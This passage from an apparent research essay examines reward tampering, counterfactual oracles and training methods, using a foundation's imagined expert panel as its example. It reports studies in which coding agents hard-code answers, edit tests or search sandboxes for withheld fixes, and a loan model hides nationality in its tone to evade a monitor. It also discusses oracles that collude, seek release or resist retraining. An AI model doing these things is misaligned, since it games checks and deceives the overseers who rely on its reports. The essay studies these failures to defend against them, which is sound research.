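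The system may also have a reason to protect its own model of the world. Suppose its reward depends on its beliefs, and its current model represents 90% confidence in one of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If a retrained model represented the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account when it plans may therefore have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model (Claim 8). The foundation could then have a system that resists retraining that would improve its predictions. The remedy is to build an agent that plans as if its model will never change.

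### What the system may do to find out more

An agent that cannot change the verdict can still gain by learning more about it. Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user, which is especially relevant when the target is unobservable, because the agent can never look up the answer.

Suppose the system has to decide on 1,000 applications and has a 70% chance of agreeing with the panel on each, so it expects to make 300 mistakes. If reading the twelve experts' private correspondence would raise that chance to 90%, it would expect only 100. Unless its objective also gives weight to the experts' privacy, it has an incentive to read the letters and no reason not to. It might also press applicants for confidential results. An uninfluenceable learning process allows both, because neither changes what the panel would have concluded.

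Everitt and colleagues say that a goal of getting more information will often be desirable, because it leads the agent to learn more about its task. An agent that is uncertain how its objective will be updated may also be more careful about side effects. A counterfactual oracle has less scope for harmful investigation because it can only answer a question. But the proofs don't limit how an agent may investigate, so the foundation would have to add those limits itself.

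Uninfluenceable agents can also give too little weight to what people tell them. A direct-learning agent ignores updates it judges uninformative, and a bad likelihood function may lead it to misjudge a useful update this way. A counterfactual-reward agent may ignore a real correction, just as the robot at the concert would ignore a removed wristband. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing such agents so that they don't try to prevent changes to the learning process itself. If problems appeared, users could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function.

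### Other influences in the counterfactual world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer. But people may then do other things, such as putting the question to a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events for the two oracles. The user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if neither oracle has any influence. The first oracle does best by answering E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second oracle's answer.

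In the company example, the profit is 6 without a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p after an announced forecast p. If the user would ask one more oracle after an erasure, that oracle would announce 6 and the profit would be 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore about 7.8, ignoring the small chance of a second erasure. That answer rises to about 8.88 if the user would ask up to two more oracles, and to about 9.53 with up to three. As the number of further oracles grows, it approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design is supposed to avoid.

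The error could be dangerous if the question is about a future risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about risks want self-negating prophecies, which are warnings that lead somebody to prevent the predicted harm. Suppose the first oracle predicts that, after an erasure, a second oracle would warn people and they would prevent the harm. It then answers that no harm will occur. Usually there is no erasure, so its users read this answer and take no precautions.

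Separate organisations can cause the same problem even if nobody asks twice. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the company, with independent random draws and a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasure. When one firm's forecast is erased, the other firm's is almost always public, so each oracle learns what profit follows the other's announcement. If the market reacts equally to either firm and both oracles settle on the same forecast o, then, ignoring double erasures, o = 4.2 + 0.6o. This again gives 10.5, although each oracle learned only from its own unread forecasts. If the firms shared a random draw, both forecasts would be erased together and both oracles would learn to predict 6. But competing firms would have to arrange this, and they may not know about each other's oracles.

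Oracles might also collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this for another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a limited list of answers that its users consider safe. Suppose the users trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which take 10 bits to specify. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, they would have to score and shut down the first oracle before starting the second, which requires checking each half separately.

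Wei Dai describes a further problem that he calls "reward takeover". The label for an erased question might be, for instance, a share price that the grader looks up three months later. If a hostile AI or government controls the source of the label by then, the most accurate prediction is whatever value the hostile party will put there. That value could contain instructions that serve the hostile party's interests, and an accurate oracle would pass them on to its users today. The hostile party would have to do this in a world where an erasure happened in order to gain influence in one where it didn't. Shorter forecasting periods would give it less time to take control, and shorter answers would leave less room for instructions.

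If the foundation convened a real panel, it would have to spend a month keeping other AI systems from influencing the experts. With an imaginary panel, it can stipulate that there is no such influence, but it would still need to know whether the predictor makes the same assumption.

### Reward beyond the current question

Armstrong and O'Rourke require episodic reward, which means the oracle optimizes only its reward for the current question. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't guarantee this. An oracle that also optimized for the success of later copies of itself could write an answer that helps them, even though it would be off by the time anyone read the answer.

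Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the algorithm. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Ofer imagined a procedure that completely randomises a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. If this went on long enough, it would leave a model whose behaviour also makes it succeed in future episodes. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent follows the loss for a single episode, so it should move away from parameters that sacrifice the current episode for later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought his argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

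Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, thought that gradient descent might also produce models that care about later episodes, because such models may be simpler or easier to find. In the real world, a system's actions in one episode can affect the next, and a model that has learned to plan ahead within an episode might keep planning past its end. Christiano said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward for each episode. This is a good answer to the worry that training rewards long-range planning, but it doesn't settle which model training finds when several do equally well on the current episode.

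An oracle with strictly episodic reward might still hope for release before its shutdown. Its answer can't cause that, because nobody will have read it by then. But the oracle might reason that other oracles think as it does, so if it writes a message designed to free oracles, an earlier oracle probably did too. Its answer would then be evidence that whoever the earlier message helped may be about to free this one.

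Rare erasures make this problem worse. Suppose an erasure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a dangerous answer would score one point less than an honest one, and release is worth 1,000 points. The honest answer's average advantage is then only 0.001 points. If writing the dangerous answer raised the oracle's estimate of its chance of release by one in a million, that would cancel the advantage. Capping the value of release at ten points would raise the increase needed to one in 10,000. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that considers only what its answer causes, but the developers would have to make sure they had trained such an agent.

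Two other objections are easier to answer. The first is that an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message by accident, and people would read 999 out of every 1,000 of its answers. But random text is very unlikely to persuade anybody, and developers can train the oracle before anyone reads what it writes. The second is that giving zero reward for the answers people read might disrupt learning. The random draw doesn't depend on the answer, so these zeros reduce every answer's expected reward by the same factor and leave the best answer unchanged. They can still slow learning, so developers could skip the training update on those questions.

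### Which objections defeat the protection

An unobservable target still requires a predictor, and the foundation's predictor, officers and files can all be corrupted. The proofs also cannot be applied directly to trained systems, whether or not anyone records the target, because a network may have a different objective from the one it was trained on.

The remaining objections add conditions. Developers have to limit how the system can gather information, avoid asking a second oracle after an erasure, coordinate the random draws of separate oracles, and keep hostile parties away from the source of the labels. The system's objective must also depend only on what its answer causes within the current episode. Developers cannot assume that a trained network meets this last condition, because that depends on the objective the network actually learned.

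## What have experiments shown about tampering and about removing the incentive for it?

The proofs describe what an agent could gain by tampering. Experiments can show how often AI systems tamper when they get the chance, and whether they stop when tampering no longer increases their reward. Most of this evidence comes from programming tasks, where software tests determine the reward, and from small simulated worlds.

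### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. Each problem came in a folder with the test cases and the script that ran them, and the agents could read and change both. They had ten minutes per problem. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

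An agent that copies the expected outputs into its program is gaming the tests, because the tests stay as they were. An agent that edits the tests is tampering. For nine of the problems the tests themselves were faulty, either because they rejected some valid answers or because they contradicted the problem statement. The number of runs with each behaviour was as follows:

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, sound tests (145 runs) | Hard-coded answers, faulty tests (9 runs) | Edited tests (154 runs) | Deleted tests (154 runs) |
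|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In 462 runs, the agents hard-coded answers 13 times and edited the tests once. Nine of the 13 hard-coding cases involved faulty tests, some of which were almost impossible to pass honestly.

Even the single edit is a mild example. After its first attempt to run the test script failed, Gemini changed the script, apparently because it thought the script mishandled input and output. It also removed the time limit, but the program it submitted was correct under the original script too. The deletions gained Gemini nothing, since it deleted the script only after its program had passed every test. Gabor and colleagues suspect that Gemini's training taught it to clean up its own test files. They count the edit as reward hacking but not the deletions,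 which they put at five in their results and six in another passage.

These rates are low, given that the agents had full access to the tests. But the agents date from 2025, they had little time, and contest problems may not resemble other work. Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider range of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a different set-up and found no significant trend over time in how often the models cheated. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each generation, but they also solved more problems, so the newer models may cheat on harder tasks instead.

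Claude Code often submitted a program that worked for many inputs but did not solve the problem in general. Three of these programs passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, which had gaps even though Claude Code had never seen them.

### Searching for an answer that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied models that had no access to the tests. Gui gave eight coding models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The projects' developers had already solved these problems, but Gui removed all later versions from the models' copy of each project. Gui also blocked the network and made the files read-only, so the models could only read, reason and propose a fix.

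Nearly every model looked for the existing answer anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Models first looked for later versions of the project in Git, the program that records its history. They then searched Git's internal storage for deleted versions, and finally the rest of the disk.

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a fault in Linux's networking code. In its written reasoning, it guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be in the stored data. It looked for later versions, checked for deleted ones, tried the network and searched the disk for a second copy of the source code. When all of that failed, it settled on its own plan.

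On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models made an attempt. The other two tasks were easy. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a missing file-type label. The models differed a lot. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the last ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing suspicious on those ten except query the installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, also did nothing suspicious on all 20 tasks except make that kind of query.

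Gui's classification is probably too strict in places. Its most severe category includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons, and Gui makes an explicit exception only for package queries on the build-system task. The results also combine the three runs for each model and task, so they don't show what share of runs contained a search. Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. That's plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't train any models.

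Gui's results suggest an argument for never convening the foundation's panel. A system could search for the panel's verdicts on two hundred old applications if they were in a safe, but no search could find them if the panel had never met. Gui did not test this inference, because every task had a real solution outside the sandbox.

The study also gives a reason to doubt how strong the argument is. The models searched the sandbox even though it held no answer. Cancelling the panel would guarantee that a search for its verdicts fails, but the system might still search and find other things. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer the same commands would reach other projects and login credentials. On the foundation's computers they might reach the predictor, which would still be scoring the system's decisions.

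### Training with and without access to the tests

Gabor and Gui both measured models after training. Other experiments leave an opening for tampering during training and test whether the model learns to use it. In an early example, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that language models could progress from flattering users to subtler forms of reward tampering.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They compared training in which the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests with training in which it could not. No prompt suggested rewriting the function.

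Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first steps of training, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about ten steps they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, which were too hard for them to earn much reward. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

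After training, Wu and Tang gave every model write access on new problems to see how many would tamper. They measured honest problem-solving separately, without write access:

| Model | Access during training | Tampered when able to | Solved new problems honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

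Preventing the model's actions from affecting the tests during training therefore eliminated nearly all of the tampering and also made the models better at programming. The models trained without access rarely tampered even when they later got the chance, though results from models this small may be weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.

Wu and Tang also tried leaving write access in place and penalising tampering. When they reduced the reward for solutions if the model's internal activations resembled those for taking shortcuts, tampering fell to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. A penalty from an outside language model that judged each solution reduced it to 31.6% and 23.6%, respectively. Both penalties reduced tampering substantially, but the rates remained far above those without write access. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler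 than intervening on a model's internal activations.

Tampering also depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned sooner to rewriting the tests. The experiment covered only programming, but the result could be a problem for the foundation if the imagined panel's verdicts are hard to predict, because honest work would then earn little reward at first.

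The original tests remained on file throughout both conditions. The models trained without access couldn't alter them, and Wu and Tang could consult them at any time.

### Rating one action while taking another

Developers can't always take away a system's access to its overseer. For example, an assistant that talks to its user every day will influence that user. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even if the agent could influence all of its feedback.

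In their method, the overseer rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest rating without looking any further ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training uses only the rated action.

Suppose the foundation's system can either assess an application honestly or flatter the officers. The officers would rate honest assessment at 1 and flattery at 0, but flattery puts them in such a good mood that they add 10 points to whatever they rate next. If they always rate the action the system has just taken, flattery scores 10 and honest assessment scores 1.

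Suppose the system now draws two actions, each with an even chance of being flattery. It will carry out flattery half the time, which raises the rating by 5 points on average, whichever action the officers are rating. Honesty then averages 6 points and flattery 5, the same 1-point difference as if flattery had no effect on the officers.

In general, let δ(s, k) be the true rating of action k in state s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. Policy-gradient training, a standard method, changes the agent's parameters in proportion to the observed rating times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes action k more likely. The average change is

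E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into two factors because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so only the true ratings remain.

This requires tampering to add the same amount to the rating of every action. If the officers read a slanted summary and conclude that slanted summaries are excellent, only slanted summaries get the extra points, and the proof fails. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely chose actions of this kind, but they didn't prove it.

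Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The agent receives its feedback through pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks in each pair encodes a number. The agent can therefore change its feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

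| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
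| Training directly on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling explains only part of the fall from 78% to 6%. The approval agents learned from the ratings of a network that had already mastered the task using the true rewards, so they had much better guidance than the standard agent. They also didn't plan ahead, so they tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for blocks. When each approval method is compared with and without decoupling, tampering falls from 26% to 12% for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and from 18% to 6% for policy gradient.

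Even the agent trained directly on the true rewards moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. The policy-gradient version earned only about 7% fewer points than this agent, and the Q-learning version earned about 20% fewer.

In testing, the tampering detector caught every episode in which a standard agent that had not trained against it tampered. But an agent that did train against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

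Decoupled approval would demand a lot of human overseers. Most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps using only simulated ratings, and people could never supply that many ratings. They would also have to judge actions whose consequences they never see.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. An agent can therefore learn to disable a sensor to get more reward later, even if disabling it brings no immediate reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed that credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each action its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

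They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on independent, high-quality tests.

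In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without using the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and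 changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

The penalty may not have taught the first model to evade the monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

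Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is the clearest case of tampering. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode once it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. The main experiment calculated the best policy for different planning horizons, and blocking the camera became more likely as the horizon grew.

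*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for a version with a neural network, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

MONA did not reduce performance in that environment, because the overseer already knew the best honest strategy. In general it will, because a MONA agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA training would be unlikely to produce "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol and which surprised top players of the board game Go. They thought in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

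MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. The foundation's system would no longer gain by acting now to secure a favourable rating next month, but it would still gain by making today's recommendation sound better than it is.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears on how to build a predictor. In the loan environment, they replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a second, frozen model make the decision. The model in training could not change the frozen model, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. Approval again depended on what the action led to, and the hidden signals came back.

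Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if an overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. The foundation's predictor would likewise have to estimate what the panel would think of a decision rather than how well the decision will score.

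Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of the camera trick, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's configurations ran only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe, or whether longer training would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering.

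### Both methods keep the overseer's ratings

Decoupled approval and MONA protect the reward by making it independent of certain effects of the agent's actions, but neither makes the overseer's judgement unobservable. With decoupled approval, the agent may never carry out the action that the overseer rates, but the rating is real and goes into the training data. MONA also needs an actual rating for every step. The two methods are therefore evidence that supports making a target uninfluenceable, but they don't support leaving it unrecorded.

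The researchers also needed that record to find out whether their methods worked. In REALab, the standard agent's observed rewards were roughly 300 times as large as normal, so without the true feedback for comparison, it would have looked like the most successful agent. In the programming environment, the model trained in the ordinary way earned more reward than the MONA model but wrote worse programs, which only the independent tests revealed.

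None of these experiments trained a system towards an unrecorded judgement, so they can't show whether secrecy would add protection. It could have added little in REALab, where every rating was recorded and the best decoupled agent tampered in 6% of episodes, the same share as an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

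## Can training track a target that never appears in the data?

Suppose the foundation has run its system for five years and has complete files on 10,000 applications, including the referees' reports, the programme officers' ratings and the results of every funded project. One hypothesis is that the panel would have agreed with the officers on every application. Another is that it would have disagreed only on 800 ambitious proposals without preliminary results, which the officers rated low after an hour's reading. Under this second hypothesis, the panel would have approved those proposals after spending a month checking their methods.

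Both hypotheses predict the same files, because they differ only about meetings that never took place. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here that ratio is 1, so someone who started out 70% confident in the first hypothesis should still be 70% confident after 10,000 files or ten million.

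Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Data identify a quantity if any two hypotheses that give it different values also make different predictions about the data. Collecting more data of the same kind helps when a quantity is only hard to estimate, but not when the data don't identify it.

The foundation does know one half of the comparison, since it can run its system on any application, real or invented, and look at d(x). In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used such tests to study two agents that had learned to fetch a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In the kinds of maze agent A had trained in, both agents went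 left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, this probability stayed at 0.996 for agent B but fell to 0.536 for agent A, which had learned to follow the floor.

The foundation could run a similar test of whether the system responds to preliminary results, by adding some to an ambitious proposal and checking whether the decision changes. But Déletang and colleagues could tell which agent had learned the wrong rule because they knew where the pill was. The foundation doesn't know whether the panel would have given weight to preliminary results, so it can't tell whether a system that gives them weight is making a mistake.

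### The link between ratings and verdicts

A system can learn about the panel's verdicts from the officers' ratings only if it assumes something about how the two are related. The designers of a direct-learning agent have to supply this assumption as a likelihood function. The agent can't correct the function from data because it never observes the intended rewards, and Everitt and colleagues warn that its inferences are highly sensitive to the function the designers choose.

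Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let v be the share of applications that the panel would approve. Let a be the probability that the officers give a high rating to an application the panel would approve, and b the probability that they give one to an application it would reject. The share of high ratings is then

h = va + (1 − v)b.

The foundation can measure h, but v, a and b are all unknown. If half of the ratings are high, each of these combinations fits perfectly:

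| v | a | b | Chance that the panel would approve an application with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

A high rating is good evidence of approval in the first row and of rejection in the second. In the third row it is evidence of neither, because the panel would approve 90% of applications whether their ratings were high or low. A million more ratings would let the foundation estimate h very precisely but would not help it choose between the rows.

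Adding the referees' scores would give the foundation more equations but also more unknowns. If referees and officers tend to agree, they are probably responding to the same thing, but it could be the applicant's reputation.

An agent that assumes nothing about how observed reward relates to true reward can do very badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only a possibly corrupted version of that reward, and the corruption can differ from state to state. Its regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret possible.

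The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Wherever the true reward is r in the first world, it is 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

Suppose the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. The best and worst earnings in the mirror world are then also 90 and 10. An agent that earns 60 in the first world earns 40 in the mirror world, so its regret is 30 in the first and 50 in the second. However the agent behaves, the two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

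According to the 2017 paper, this isn't surprising, because if every form of corruption is allowed, there need be no connection between what the agent sees and what is true. But another theorem in the paper shows that a modest assumption may not be enough. Suppose corruption affects at most two states, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. An agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward, much like the direct-learning agent, can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. The agent explores every state and settles in the one that looks best, which may be corrupt. It never discovers the corruption, because it learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state.

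The agent can do better if it can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's careful evaluation. If at most q states give corrupt reports, the agent can find a state's true reward by taking a majority vote of reports about it from more than 2q states. In the foundation's case, five officers would be enough if at most two of them could be wrong about an application.

However, the theorem requires every uncorrupted report to be exactly right. If all five officers spend an hour on an ambitious proposal and all five misjudge it, the result of the vote will also be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues note that, without such an assumption, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

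### Separating what people want from what they get wrong

The foundation might instead try to work out what its officers value and predict what people with those values would decide if they had a month. To do this, it would have to separate the officers' values from their errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't provide this separation. They assume that an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call the person's policy π. The observer wants to explain π by a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The explanation fits if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the explanation fit. To prove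 this, they choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

For example, officers who turn down ambitious proposals may dislike risk. Or they may love ambitious science but misjudge it under time pressure. They may even want to hold science back but be so bad at it that they usually fund good projects.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any explanation that fits can be turned into the policy π with a little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd explanations are almost that simple. One describes a person who wants nothing and just follows π. Another describes a perfectly rational person whose only wish at each moment is to do what π prescribes.

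Every explanation of the officers' behavior also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Suppose one explanation is that officers want good science and pursue it with certain biases. If we reverse both what they want and how they pursue it, the new explanation predicts the same behavior. The foundation therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether its officers are for good science or against it.

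These results depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest, though they give good reasons. A full account of human error would have to cover anchoring, for instance, in which irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for something, including how strong the effect is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

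They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which no observation can supply, but they don't think the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

How much this affects the foundation depends on whether its target is what the twelve experts truly value or the verdict they would write down after a month-long meeting. Even a recording of the meeting wouldn't settle what they truly value. The meeting would settle the verdict, and a predictor with enough examples of such verdicts would never need to separate values from errors. But the foundation has no examples. To get from an hour's judgement to a month's, it has to decide which parts of the officers' ratings come from haste and would disappear with more time. That requires separating values from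 errors, which can't be done from behaviour alone.

Officers may also misjudge an application because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of outcomes and the system learns to produce what they prefer. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide them.

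When people see everything that happened, their choices contain enough information to determine every outcome's value up to a constant. The model assumes that the probability of preferring one outcome to another depends on the difference in their values, in a way the developers know, so the developers can calculate that difference from how often people choose each outcome. When people see only part of what happened, they judge each outcome by its average value over everything they think might have happened, so the developers can learn only these averages from their choices.

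Suppose the officers see glowing referees' reports but can't tell whether the referees are independent experts or the applicant's friends, and they consider both equally likely. If they value such an application at 5, the true values could be 10 with independent referees and 0 with friends, 5 in both cases, or 0 and 10. Further ratings of this kind would fit all three possibilities equally well. If the officers could sometimes find out who the referees were, their ratings of those applications would remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues show more generally that, if developers know exactly what the evaluators believe, the ambiguity disappears in some cases but in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

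They also mention an unrealistic case in which standard training gives the right result. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew precisely how the system behaves could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out how well such a system does on average. But if the foundation knew its system that precisely, it would already have much of what it hopes to get from validation.

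### Learning without ever seeing a loss

These results don't mean that a learner has to see its mistakes to learn. The theory of partial monitoring deals with learners that may never see them. In each round of a partial monitoring game, as Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Partial monitoring*, the learner chooses an action and the environment responds with an outcome. Under the game's fixed rules, the action and outcome determine the learner's loss and a feedback signal, which need not reveal the loss. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had from always taking the single best action.

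*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes. What matters is whether the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that might be best. If it can do this from feedback at all, perhaps by taking other and more costly actions, the game is globally observable. It is locally observable if the learner can do it using only actions that are about as good as the two it is comparing. The slowest possible growth of worst-case regret over n rounds is then as follows, with the last column ignoring constants and logarithms:

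| Type of game | Growth of regret | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Locally observable | √n | 1,000 |
| Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Neither | n | 1,000,000 |

Suppose the foundation's system can fund or reject each application and loses a point whenever the panel would have decided otherwise. If the foundation got a free panel verdict on every application it funded, the game would be locally observable, because funding an application would reveal which action matched the panel's verdict. If it could get a verdict only by paying for a panel, the game would be globally observable but not locally observable. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that learning is slower in games of this second kind because the learner may have to take the full loss from gathering information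 every time it wants to know more.

If the system never receives any information about the panel, the game belongs in the last row, which *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) labels "hopeless". For example, the panel might approve 60% of applications in one world and 40% in another. A system that can't tell the applications apart should fund them all in the first world and reject them all in the second. Since it can't tell the worlds apart either, it funds the same share p in both. Compared with the best action, it makes 0.2(1 − p) extra mistakes per application in the first world and 0.2p in the second. At least one of these rates is always 0.1 or more, so in at least one world the system makes at least 100 extra mistakes per 1,000 applications, however long it keeps learning.

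The foundation's task is harder than this game because the foundation wants to make the right decision on each application, not just choose the better of two blanket policies.

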